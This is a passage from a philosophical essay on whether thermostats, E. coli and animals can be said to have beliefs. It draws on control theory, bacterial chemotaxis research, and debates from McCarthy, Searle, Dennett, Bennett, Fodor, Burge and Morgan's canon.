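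According to success semantics, if the integral controller's state has a content, it concerns heat loss rather than the weather. Suppose that someone opens a window and the room now loses 0.2 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. With 0 outside, h settles at 4, and 20 − 10h would give an outdoor temperature of −20. The heating still succeeds, because the room is at 20. For a rate of 4 to succeed, the room at 20 degrees must lose 4 degrees an hour, for whatever reason.

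The formula causes a worse problem when the dial moves. Suppose it is 0 outside, h is 2, and someone turns the target up from 20 to 22. A rate of 2 holds the room at 20 only if it is 0 outside, and at 22 only if it is 2 outside. So even with the window shut, no outdoor temperature would make the stored rate right for both settings, and if we demand a condition that works for *any* desire, there is none. The state is suited to one target, and when the target changes, the device has to find a new rate by trial and error.

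Another controller, by contrast, stores an estimate E of the outdoor temperature and always heats at 0.1 × (d − E). It lowers its estimate while the room is too cold and raises it while the room is too warm. As long as nobody touches the dial, it can behave exactly as the integral controller does. When the dial goes from 20 to 22, its heating rate changes at once to 2.2, the correct rate for holding 22. Its stored state has the same success condition at every dial setting, namely that O = E. So two devices can behave identically until their goals change, even though only one of them contains a state with a stable content.

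### Does good control require a model?

Two theorems seem to show something stronger, that any good controller *must* represent what it controls. One appears in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In their set-up, a system takes various states with fixed probabilities, and a regulator responds to each state with an action, possibly chosen at random. The state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator's task is to make the outcomes as uniform as possible, as measured by entropy, which is lower when outcomes are more predictable. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. If a regulator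 responded to one state sometimes with an action that led to outcome A and sometimes with one that led to outcome B, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two was already more common. And if two actions led to the same outcome, switching between them would only make the regulator more complicated.

So "being a model" here means that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. An on-off thermostat does this by heating when the room is cold. A boulder that holds a door open does too, if doing the same thing in every state is the best policy. The theorem places no requirement on what is inside the regulator, so it doesn't support the claim that thermostats have internal representations. John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gets a stronger result by requiring the regulator to store information about the system before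 receiving one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, what it stores must preserve everything that its evidence indicates about the system's state. The variety of tasks forces the regulator to have a model, much as the variety of settings forced the sensor reading to have a definite content.

In the 1970s, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle, which concerns what is inside the controller. Suppose a linear controller must completely remove the effect of an outside disturbance, even if the system it controls differs slightly from the one its designer assumed. Then its feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For an unknown but steady outdoor temperature, that copy is an integrator, which holds its output steady when its input is zero. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell smoothly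 every day, the loop would need a component that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

The heated room shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the target is 20 degrees. A controller with no integrator that heats at 0.4 times the shortfall settles at 16 when it is 0 outside and at 18 when it is 10 outside. One could add an outdoor thermometer and heat at 0.1 × (20 − O), where O is the outdoor temperature. The room then reaches 20 if the house loses 0.1 degrees an hour per degree of difference between inside and outside. If the house loses 0.11 instead, the room settles at about 18.2 when it is 0 outside. Only a controller with an integrator reaches the target in both houses.

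This result does concern inner structure, but the "model" is very thin. The integrator matches only the fact that the disturbance is constant. It contains nothing about walls, windows or weather, which is why the same component works in every house. The value at which it settles does carry information about present conditions, but that isn't enough for representation, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it to anything. The principle also leaves out the ordinary on-off thermostat, which is not linear and doesn't need an integrator because it allows the room temperature to drift within a band. If anything, these theorems make the liberality objection harder to answer, because they show how little a device needs in order to mirror its surroundings.

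### McCarthy and Searle

We could still ask whether it is useful to call any of these states a belief. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguishes usefulness from legitimacy. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is legitimate, though he admits that it is hardly ever useful. He defends the practice partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy.

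McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. It also has no concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language, not to the device. He prefers whichever ascription explains the behaviour with the fewest beliefs, which is why he ascribes none to stones. He also mentions a version with separate beliefs about what the temperature is and what it should be, which he thinks is better if we want to allow for a faulty thermometer. The content T = s was derived for this version.

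His best argument is that thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and the description in terms of beliefs fits all of them. He also describes a time when his house was too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Talking about beliefs helped him list what might have gone wrong, but a plumber could have made the same list by asking which sensor was reading low.

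The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he thinks a thermostat is not even a candidate for having them. In his view, we speak metaphorically when we say that a door or a thermostat knows something, because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. McCarthy replied that Searle had misread him as ascribing beliefs to all machines, including telephones and light switches, when he meant only systems that are best described that way. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if every set had at most one member, but once we have a number system, it would be perverse to leave out 0 and 1.

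Neither Searle nor McCarthy gives the other much reason to change his mind. Searle starts from claim 4 of the liberality objection, that thermostats have no beliefs, and repeating that claim gives someone who rejects it no reason to accept it. His list is also too demanding, since my belief that the floor will hold me is neither anxious nor dogmatic. But McCarthy's analogy works only if belief is a single series, with thermostats at the bottom and people further up, which Searle denies. Searle's remark about purposes is more interesting because it offers a reason for that denial.

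### Dennett's lectern and Bennett's unity condition

For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably, and in many different situations, by what he calls the intentional strategy. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett himself asks whether this makes the lectern in his lecture room a believer. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no predictions that we didn't already have.

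But engineers don't need the strategy for a thermostat either. If being a believer depended on how clever the observer was, the thermostat would believe things from the householder's point of view and not from the engineer's. Dennett rejects this, because he holds that how well the strategy works on something is an objective fact, whoever uses it. But the strategy always works to some extent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of this. They interpret a system by pairing it with an imagined environment that contains a success signal, and the interpretation fits if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of success there. Every system fits at least a trivial interpretation, such as one with an environment in which nothing the system does affects its chances, so that all behaviour is equally good. McGregor and colleagues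 still think that a theory of agency should cover thermostats, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. That seems reasonable, but then merely having an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals can't be what makes something a believer.

Bennett's unity condition tries to say when such an interpretation is warranted and not just possible. It requires talk of beliefs to unify behaviour that no single mechanism covers. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett counts behaviour as covered by a single mechanism when one kind of sensory input always leads to one kind of movement, allowing for variation in a few parameters. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit has a switch that closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and this explains everything it does without mentioning 68 as a goal. Bennett concludes that the account in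 terms of beliefs is not just unnecessary but false.

His second case is a chameleon. When it catches a fly with its tongue, we naturally suppose it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. But if we found that the fly's position controlled the tongue through one simple causal link, most of us would think our first account had been wrong. An animal that finds food by sight, smell and sound, and gets it by digging, climbing, swimming or keeping still, is different because these behaviours have nothing in common except that they tend to get food.

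Donald Davidson took Bennett's test to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when we discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that whether the animal has beliefs depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have thoughts about them. Bennett answers that if the creature has one kind of movement and one kind of trigger, he would think worse of his theory if it credited the creature with thoughts. If many different cues trigger the movement, the creature passes his test anyway. This answer is fair, but it rests on intuitions about simple creatures, which are what people disagree about.

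The unity condition excludes the thermostat with a dial, because "heats when the reading is below the setting" covers every setting. It also excludes the integral controller, because all of its behaviour follows from one rule for changing h. The controller with an estimate of the outdoor temperature needs a slightly longer rule, but it is also excluded. Dennett's elaborate thermostat, which can see, hear and order fuel from a dealer, would probably meet the condition.

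Bennett offers his condition only as a necessary one, and it could not be sufficient. Imagine a house with twenty unconnected gadgets. One lowers the blinds on hot afternoons, another opens a vent when the air is damp, and another lights the boiler. No single mechanism covers everything the house does, but "it does what will keep the rooms comfortable" sums it up. Yet it is hard to see what in the house would be the belief, because each gadget has its own trigger and no state combines with different desires to produce different actions, as Whyte's formula requires. The thermostat with a dial has such a state, but its behaviour has no variety. Anyone combining Bennett's condition with Whyte's formula should therefore require that the varied behaviour come from a shared state.

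### Whose goal is it?

Searle's remark about tools suggests another reason to exclude thermostats. Perhaps the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees belongs to the person who set the dial or the engineer who designed the device, and the thermostat has no goals of its own that its states could help satisfy.

According to Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Dennett holds in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* that a machine has "desires" only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal has them only because of what natural selection favoured its features for. Bennett asks how, in that case, people managed to attribute thoughts and wants for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He thinks that what matters is how a thing behaves, and would behave, across a range of surroundings, whether it is an animal or an artefact.

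A goal's origin can't disqualify it, because that would also rule out many ordinary human goals. People don't choose to be hungry, but their hunger is still theirs even though it evolved. If a friend asks me to keep a fire going and I agree, keeping it going becomes my goal, although the idea was hers. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about AI assistants, classifies agents by whether someone else holds a revocable mandate over them, not by where their goals came from. Under this scheme, a program that learns a game by playing against itself counts as autonomous, although people built it. Ferreira also observes that feedback explains how a device pursues a target once the target is active, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter. That question doesn't arise for the thermostat, because it has only one target at a time and somebody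 else sets it.

Success semantics needs a fact about what counts as success, which is more basic than whether the goal is the thermostat's own. The thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees low shows that each way of supplying this fact has a drawback. If we go by behaviour alone, its goal with the dial at 20 is a room at 22, which it normally achieves. This account doesn't need a designer, but it can't treat the steady two-degree difference as an error. If we go by the designer's scale, the goal is 20 and the sensor is wrong, but the error then depends on the designer's intentions. A candle under the sensor causes a failure on either account, so behaviour alone allows for some mistakes, but not constant ones.

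The owner's purposes are a poor substitute for the scale in determining what the thermostat's states are about. Suppose she sets the dial to 5 degrees while she is away, to keep the pipes from freezing. The room stays at 5, but a pipe in the outer wall freezes anyway. Her plan has failed, although the thermostat has done what its dial required. If its states got their contents from her plans, the same reading would be about pipes this week and about comfort the next, with no change in the device.

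So a designer's goal can serve as the goal that success semantics requires, as long as we don't mind that the standard of correctness comes from outside the thermostat. Many people will still feel that the goal isn't the thermostat's own. I suspect this is mostly because failure doesn't harm the thermostat, and has little to do with who supplied the goal. If the room stays cold, the people in it suffer and the thermostat doesn't, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve.

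## The bacterium that swims towards food

Unlike a thermostat, a bacterium has no owner or designer, so if it has a goal, the goal comes from natural selection. The best test case is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium whose steering biologists understand almost molecule by molecule. Chemotaxis is swimming up or down a chemical gradient, and attractants are the chemicals that draw a bacterium in.

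### Runs, tumbles and a four-second comparison

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and swims by rotating about six thin filaments called flagella. Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the cell has only two ways of moving. When its motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and push it along a gently curving path, called a run, for about a second on average. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles more or less on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then runs again in a new, largely random direction.

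In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in three dimensions with a microscope that followed them automatically. One track, which Lecuit reproduces in the lecture slides *Cellular Motility*, contains 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. The cells set off in random directions and never turn towards food. In a gradient, though, runs that happen to carry a cell towards more attractant last longer, while runs the other way keep their usual length.

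Berg explains why the bacterium doesn't compare the concentrations at its two ends. A swimming cell absorbs more molecules at the front whichever way it is going, so the comparison would favour every direction. It has to compare the current concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed this in *Salmonella*, a close relative, by switching cells suddenly from one uniform concentration to another. A drop in concentration made them tumble and a rise made them swim smoothly, although neither liquid contained a gradient. In a 1974 experiment that Berg describes, an enzyme produced attractant throughout the liquid, and *E. coli* made longer runs in every direction.

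Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison reaches. They tethered cells to glass, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and gave them brief pulses of attractant. After a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise for about a second, then less likely for about three seconds. The two effects were equal in size. The cell therefore gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative one, and responds to the difference. If the concentration is steady, the two cancel and the cell swims as usual.

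### A memory made of methyl groups

The comparison depends on a short chain of reactions.

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant.
2. This makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, less active.
3. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, so the cell now has less CheY with phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles less and its run goes on for longer.
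5. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again and cancels the effect of the attractant.

The methylation level is a memory because it lags behind the concentration. Mutants without the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups respond to the concentration over the past second much as normal cells do, but they don't subtract the concentration over the seconds before that.

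A simple model shows how the subtraction works. Let L be the logarithm of the current concentration and M the methylation level, on a scale chosen to match L. Let A be CheA's activity and A₀ its resting value. Then, with k and r as positive constants:

- A = A₀ − k × (L − M);
- M changes at the rate r × (A₀ − A), which by the first equation equals rk × (L − M).

So M always moves towards L. When the concentration is steady, M catches up and A returns exactly to A₀, however high the concentration is. When the concentration is rising, M lags behind, so A stays below A₀ and the cell tumbles less.

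Biologists call this full return to the resting value exact adaptation. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler argued in 1997 that it does not require precise amounts of each protein, as long as the methylation enzymes respond only to how active the receptors are. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by changing the amounts of the proteins in living cells. The cells' resting tumbling rate and adaptation time changed a great deal, but adaptation remained exact. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the mechanism is a form of integral control, which the better heating controller also uses.

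### How little the cell needs to know

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information CheA's activity carries about changes in concentration. In gradients that extend over millimetres or centimetres, it carries about 0.01 bits per second. A cell would need about 1 bit per run to distinguish swimming up the gradient from swimming down it, and a run lasts about a second. Yet the cells climbed at about 66% of the greatest speed possible with the information they had.

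The cells also lose most of the information that reaches their receptors, because their own signalling is noisy. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly and colleagues calculated that, in shallow gradients, the arrival of molecules at the receptors carries at least about a hundred times as much information as CheA's activity retains.

Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that this need not make the cell a poor navigator. Suppose the cell swims at speed v in a plane, and every direction is equally likely after a tumble. Let g be the steepness of the gradient, α the strength of the cell's response and t the usual length of a run. A run at angle θ to the gradient then lasts t(1 + αg cos θ) on average, and takes the cell vt(1 + αg cos θ) cos θ up the gradient. Over all directions, cos θ averages 0 and cos² θ averages ½, so the cell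 drifts up the gradient at speed αgv/2. Random errors lengthen some runs and shorten others regardless of direction, so they cancel out.

This holds only for shallow gradients and simple errors. The noise still slows the cell. An ideal cell that used all the information available to it would climb a few times faster, according to simulations in Endres (2026), *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* But if Endres is right, a cell can do well over many runs even though its signal is often wrong on a single run. That matters for a theory that ties the content of a state to the success of the actions it causes.

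### What the signal to keep running would be about

A lower than usual level of CheY with phosphate attached makes the cell keep running, so we can call it the run signal. In his 2000 article *Motile Behavior of Bacteria*, Berg wrote that *E. coli* can "decide whether life is getting better or worse", which suggests that the signal means something like "sugar is increasing". It could also mean "food lies ahead" or "keep swimming". If the cell's goal is to reach food, we can compare the first two meanings with the conditions under which a longer run helps the cell reach it.

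| Situation | "Sugar is increasing" | "Food lies ahead" | Does the longer run bring the cell to more food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell swims up a gradient of a usable sugar | true | true | yes |
| A usable sugar increases everywhere at once | true | false | no more than tumbling would |
| The cell has just swum past the richest spot | true of the last few seconds | false | no |
| The signal fluctuates at random while the cell swims down a gradient | false | false | no |
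| The cell swims up a gradient of a sugar that it cannot use | true | false | no |

Success semantics therefore favours "food lies ahead", or more exactly "swimming on will reach more food than turning at random would". A theory based on causes would favour "sugar is increasing", since an increase in sugar usually produces the signal.

Either way, the signal would often be wrong. If a guess between two equally likely options is right with probability p, it carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. For 0.01 bits, p is about 0.56, so a cell that had to guess once per run whether it was going up or down would be wrong about 44% of the time. This doesn't refute the assignment of content, because success semantics assigns content by what would make the action succeed, regardless of how often that condition holds. But Ramsey's Principle covers only full beliefs, and the run signal is more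 like a slight leaning one way. Nanay's looser version, on which a correct state makes success more likely, fits it better.

It is also unclear what should count as success. Clark and Grant (2005), in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior*, found that climbing a gradient quickly and staying near its peak are conflicting goals. A model cell optimized for staying near peaks initially drifts *down* gradients on average. The response that Segall, Block and Berg measured matches a compromise between the two goals. So the same longer run might be a success for a cell that is exploring and a failure for one that ought to stay where it is, and nothing in the cell indicates which case applies.

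The third candidate, "keep swimming", is a command, which can be obeyed or disobeyed but not true or false. Success semantics leaves out this reading because it starts from the assumption that the state is a belief. But commands have success conditions too. Obeying "Duck!" helps only if something is flying at your head, but someone who shouts it has not stated that anything is. This is a reason, independent of how simple bacteria are, to reject premise 2 of the liberality objection.

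The signal affects only the motors, so it's hard to see what could make it a statement instead of a command. Millikan holds that some simple signals are both, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. The bacterium's signal seems to be one of these. In this respect, *E. coli* is less like a believer than the thermostat with a dial is, because that thermostat's sensor reading combines with many settings.

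### What the methylation level would be about

The methylation level is a better candidate for a belief because it affects behaviour only in combination with another state. Whether a cell keeps running depends on how much attractant its receptors are binding now and on how heavily methylated they are. We can therefore treat the two as partner beliefs and ask what each contributes. Continuing to run is a good idea, roughly, if there is more attractant now than a few seconds ago. The amount of binding contributes the current level, and methylation contributes the earlier one.

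On this reading, the methylation level can be false. Berg describes cells that run without tumbling for up to several minutes after a sudden large increase in attractant. During that time the methylation level is still rising, so it is too low to match the concentration of a few seconds before. He adds that swimming cells never meet such abrupt changes in the wild, because diffusion smooths them out.

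The content is still rather imprecise. The receptor that binds aspartate, an amino acid, also responds to nickel, which repels the cell. Nickel and aspartate have opposite effects on CheA, so a little aspartate without nickel could produce the same methylation level as more aspartate with some nickel. "Conditions were this good a few seconds ago" therefore describes the content better than anything about aspartate in particular. The cell also uses this record for only one thing, and can't, for instance, use it to return to a place that was better.

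### Food that isn't food

In his 1969 paper "Chemoreceptors in Bacteria", which Lecuit also reproduces, Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* detects attractants directly, rather than the energy it gets from them. He put a thin tube of a test chemical into a suspension of bacteria and counted how many swam in after an hour. Mutants that lacked the three enzymes needed to use galactose, a sugar, still swam towards it. Glycerol and pyruvate did not attract the bacteria, although the cells can use both. Cells also swim towards methyl-aspartate, the attractant in the 2021 experiments, which resembles aspartate but gives them essentially no nourishment.

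Whether a cell that pursues methyl-aspartate misrepresents anything depends on its goal. If the goal is to reach higher concentrations of whatever its receptors bind, it succeeds and the run signal is true. If the goal is nourishment, it fails and the signal is false. Whyte's account of basic desires can't settle which goal the cell has, because the cell doesn't become more likely to repeat a run that worked. We need something like Papineau's biological purposes. Selection favoured chemotaxis because it brought cells to food, so on his approach the signal is about food and the cell misrepresents methyl-aspartate as food. I think that is the more natural verdict, but we reach it by appealing to the history of selection, not to present success.

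The galactose mutant is more puzzling, because galactose is a food for *E. coli*. The signal is true if it means "food for cells of this kind lies ahead", in which case the fault lies in the cell's digestion, but false if it means "food for me lies ahead". Selection favoured the system in cells that could use galactose. For those cells the two contents were true in the same situations, so we can't use their history to choose between them.

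In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that many such states are genuine representations, and that calling them representations explains behaviour. His example is a moth that flies into a trap baited with the scent of a female. He argues that a female ready to mate explains the flight even though she is absent, so an explanation that cites only present causes must leave something out. He rejects the demand that a creature be able to detect its own errors, since this would require it to represent its own representations. He also denies that a representation must be usable offline, for instance in reasoning about something that isn't there.

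Artiga's replies to these two demands seem right, but his claim about the moth is too strong. The scent causes the flight, and the absent female matters only because past females explain why moths follow that scent. Artiga replies that, if teleosemantics is true, explaining behaviour by past functions is a way of explaining it by content. He is also defending representations, not beliefs. He notes that many kinds of evidence can lead someone to believe that it rained yesterday, and that the belief can have many different effects. The run signal's effects are not varied in this way, so someone could accept his whole argument and still deny that bacteria believe anything.

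### Fodor's paramecium

Fodor tried to exclude single-celled organisms, such as the pond-dwelling paramecium, in his 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations". His theory explains behaviour by mental representations, and critics objected that it gave no principled reason to deny them to the simplest creatures. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers 1989) describes the worry that we would have no good reason to deny them even to paper clips.

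Fodor's answer depends on which properties a creature can respond to. A law links the brightness of a light to what happens in an eye or a light-sensitive cell, so the law explains the response without anything having to represent the light. But people also respond to a shirt's being crumpled, and there are no laws about crumpled shirts as such. A crumpled shirt can affect us only through other properties, such as the pattern of light it reflects. Fodor holds that we must work out from these that the shirt is crumpled, which requires representations.

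*E. coli* fails this test, since the laws of chemistry link the concentration of aspartate to how much of it the receptors bind. The cell responds to particular molecules that usually accompany food, not to food itself. Adler found that it ignores glycerol, which is food for it, and swims towards methyl-aspartate, which isn't. If it did respond to food itself, it might seem to pass, because nourishing chemicals have little in common that a receptor could detect.

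Silvers argues that counterexamples to Fodor's distinction leave Fodor's arguments inconclusive. Critics have also questioned whether the requirement achieves anything. If we respond to crumpled shirts by way of patterns of light, perhaps we can explain each response by those patterns and the laws that govern them, without mentioning crumpledness. Applying the requirement also seems circular, because we would need to know already whether an animal represents shirts as crumpled to tell whether it responds to crumpledness itself or only to some pattern that goes with it.

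It is also difficult to use the requirement as a cut-off for belief. A person's belief that a light is bright concerns the sort of property that Fodor says a law can handle, and it is still a belief. So the test has to apply to whole creatures. A creature that can respond to crumpled shirts has representations, and can then use them for bright lights too. This may pick out the right creatures, but it doesn't explain why the person's state is a belief about brightness and the paramecium's isn't. Fodor does offer a reason for excluding the cell, which is that we don't need representations to explain what it does. But the cell's states would have the same success conditions whether or not that is true.

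### Burge's constancies

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), thinks that perceptual representation begins with perceptual constancies. As a friend walks away from you, her image on your retina shrinks, but she still looks the same height. Your visual system allows for distance, and so keeps track of her height while the stimulation of your eye changes. An organism without such capacities merely registers stimulation. Its states correlate usefully with things in the world, but nothing in how they work separates those things from what is happening at its own surface.

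*E. coli* has something that looks like a constancy. Over certain ranges of concentration, it responds to proportional changes, so a 10% rise has about the same effect whether there was little attractant to begin with or ten times as much. But it is still responding to what happens at its surface. In a fixed gradient, the change the cell detects per second is the steepness multiplied by its speed up the gradient. At 0.02 millimetres per second in a gradient of 10% per millimetre, this is about 0.2% per second. A cell going half as fast in a gradient twice as steep would get the same signal.

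The enzyme experiment shows the same limitation. When attractant increased everywhere in the liquid, the cells all behaved as if they were swimming the right way. Nothing in *E. coli* separates a change caused by its own movement from a change in its surroundings, so it clearly fails Burge's test. Your visual system, by contrast, takes account of your movement, so the room doesn't seem to spin when you turn your head.

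Burge also has an independent argument for the requirement, which is that natural selection favours what is useful, and what is useful need not be accurate. The run signal, for example, helps the cell although it is only slightly better than chance. If he is right, success semantics is fundamentally mistaken, because it defines accuracy in terms of practical success. A defender can reply that the theory concerns the conditions under which an action succeeds, not how often it succeeds. Someone who can't tell plastic ice cream from real by looking still believes that there is ice cream in front of her, so being unable to distinguish two situations doesn't by itself prevent a state from being about only one of them. But she can find out by taking a bite, whereas a cell that climbs a gradient of methyl-aspartate never corrects its mistake.

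Artiga would resist in a different way. He allows that a detector may represent only what happens at the animal's surface, but points out that it can still be wrong, for example when an experimenter stimulates it with an electrode. If so, Burge's requirement separates states about the distant world from states about the animal's surface, and the second kind could have content too.

I also doubt that a constancy makes as much difference as Burge supposes. A bacterium might have an extra protein that measures its swimming speed and scales the signal to match. It would then respond to the steepness of the gradient whatever its speed, which is a small constancy. It's hard to believe that this protein would turn a cell that represents nothing into one that perceives. Burge could reply that real perceptual systems have many constancies working together, but then he would have to say how many are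 enough, and the same difficulty arose with the range of a thermostat's desires. His requirement gives a good reason to doubt that the run signal is about food ahead of the cell. It is less useful as a cut-off for belief, since Burge meant it for perception and thinks that belief requires more.

Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, offers a third way to exclude the cell while allowing that it may represent things. He counts a representation as *mental* only if it belongs to a system whose parts together produce intelligent behaviour, and if it helps to guide that behaviour partly because of what it correlates with. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processes. The methylation level does guide behaviour because of what it correlates with, but it would be implausible to call chemotaxis intelligent or its chemistry cognitive.

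The weakness of this proposal is that "distinctively cognitive" comes close to assuming the answer. Rupert's examples help a little. One is training a neural network by passing its errors back through its connections, and another is merging several rules into one after a system has used them together to solve similar problems. Both change how a system handles later cases, which *E. coli*'s methyl groups don't do. The methyl groups record the last few seconds, and once the cell has adapted, it responds to the next change as it did before.

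## Lloyd Morgan's dog: when attributing a belief explains anything

Biologists can explain each run and tumble of a bacterium by its chemistry, and many people conclude that there is nothing left for a belief to explain. Naturalists had a similar argument about cats and dogs in the late nineteenth century. George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's who collected stories about clever animals, thought cats that opened latched doors had some idea of how doors work. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, thought such stories proved little because the people telling them had usually seen only the finished trick.

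Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the front garden. The iron gate had a latch and swung open by its own weight once the latch was up. Tony would put his head through the railings under the latch, raise it with the back of his head and go out into the road. Anyone who saw this might think he knew what a latch was for.

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan describes how the trick began. Tony liked to look out at the road through the gaps in the railings. One day he happened to look out under the latch, and his head lifted it. He drew back and began to look out elsewhere, then noticed the gate opening and ran out. From then on Morgan waited at the gate for Tony to open it. Tony poked his head through the wrong gaps less and less often, but it was nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right one. Morgan concluded that Tony never had "the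 faintest notion" of how or why looking out at that spot led to the road.

Another time, the dog freed a crooked stick that had caught in some railings. A passer-by who had watched for a couple of minutes admired the dog for knowing where the stick was catching. Morgan had watched for half an hour and had seen the dog tug at it in nearly every other way first.

Frank Ramsey's formula seems to imply that Tony had the understanding that Morgan denied him. Putting his head there gets him out if and only if raising the latch frees the gate, so by the formula he believes that raising the latch frees the gate. But it also gets him out if and only if looking out at that spot is followed by the gate's opening, and believing that takes much less understanding. As with the chicken and its caterpillars, we can't tell which content is right from one action in one place. We might be able to tell by watching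 Tony at a second gate with its latch at a different height.

Morgan's evidence is good but limited. The trick began by accident, but that doesn't show that Tony never understood it, since a person who finds a hidden door by accidentally leaning on a panel knows afterwards how to open it. The three weeks Tony took to learn the trick are better evidence that he didn't understand it, because someone who had noticed what the latch did would have gone straight to it the next day. Even so, by the end Tony may have expected the gate to open when he put his head at the latch, without any idea why it did.

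### The canon and simplicity

Morgan's rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon, is that we may never interpret an action as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". In Tony's case the higher faculty is reason, by which Morgan meant grasping how one thing brings about another. The lower one is learning from experience that a certain movement in a certain place has a pleasant result.

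Morgan expressly denied that the canon is a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, though people often take it to be one. He granted that it often seems simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to trace its performance to a long series of accidents, but replied that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. It would also be simpler, he said, to suppose that God created every species directly, or that a sudden rift in the earth's crust opened the canyon of the Colorado.

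Morgan's own reason for the canon came from evolution. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so any animal may have the lower faculty and not yet the higher, and we shouldn't credit it with the higher one without good grounds. But the animal may equally well have developed the higher faculty already, so we also need good grounds for denying that it has one. The canon is much milder than it sounds, because Morgan added in the 1903 edition that it does not exclude a higher interpretation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

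In a 1998 paper called "Morgan's Canon", the philosopher Elliott Sober proposes that one faculty is higher than another if it enables an animal to do everything the other does and more. An animal with the higher faculty should then sometimes do the additional things, and if it never does, that is evidence that it has only the lower one. Suppose that a dog that understood latches would open an unfamiliar gate half the time. If Tony fails at five unfamiliar gates, his record has a probability of about 0.03 if he understands latches, and nearly 1 if he has only learned one movement at one gate. This reasoning justifies the canon only when the animal has had a chance to show what else it can do.

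Simplicity can even favour attributing the higher faculty. If people console each other because they feel sympathy, and chimpanzees console each other in much the same way, then one evolutionary origin of sympathy in a common ancestor would explain both behaviours. Otherwise we need two separate origins for similar behaviour. Sober discussed this kind of argument in 2005, and the primatologist Frans de Waal has relied on it. It doesn't apply to thermostats, which share no ancestor with us.

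Simon Fitzpatrick goes further in "Doing Away with Morgan's Canon" (2008). He argues that none of the usual defences justifies a standing preference for lower faculties. He would replace the canon with a rule that we shouldn't accept an explanation in terms of one cognitive process unless the evidence gives us reason to prefer it to an explanation in terms of another, whether higher or lower. Where the evidence fits both, he would leave the question open, whereas Morgan would have us choose the lower process.

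Fitzpatrick's rule seems better. The main argument for a bias towards lower faculties is that people see minds too readily, as the passer-by did. But wrongly denying that an animal has a belief is also a mistake, and we can't correct for one bias by adding another unless we know how large the first one is. Fitzpatrick's rule also gives the right answer about Tony. The three weeks he took to learn the trick are evidence that he didn't understand the latch, and this evidence would convince someone who had never heard of the canon.

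### Ten correct choices

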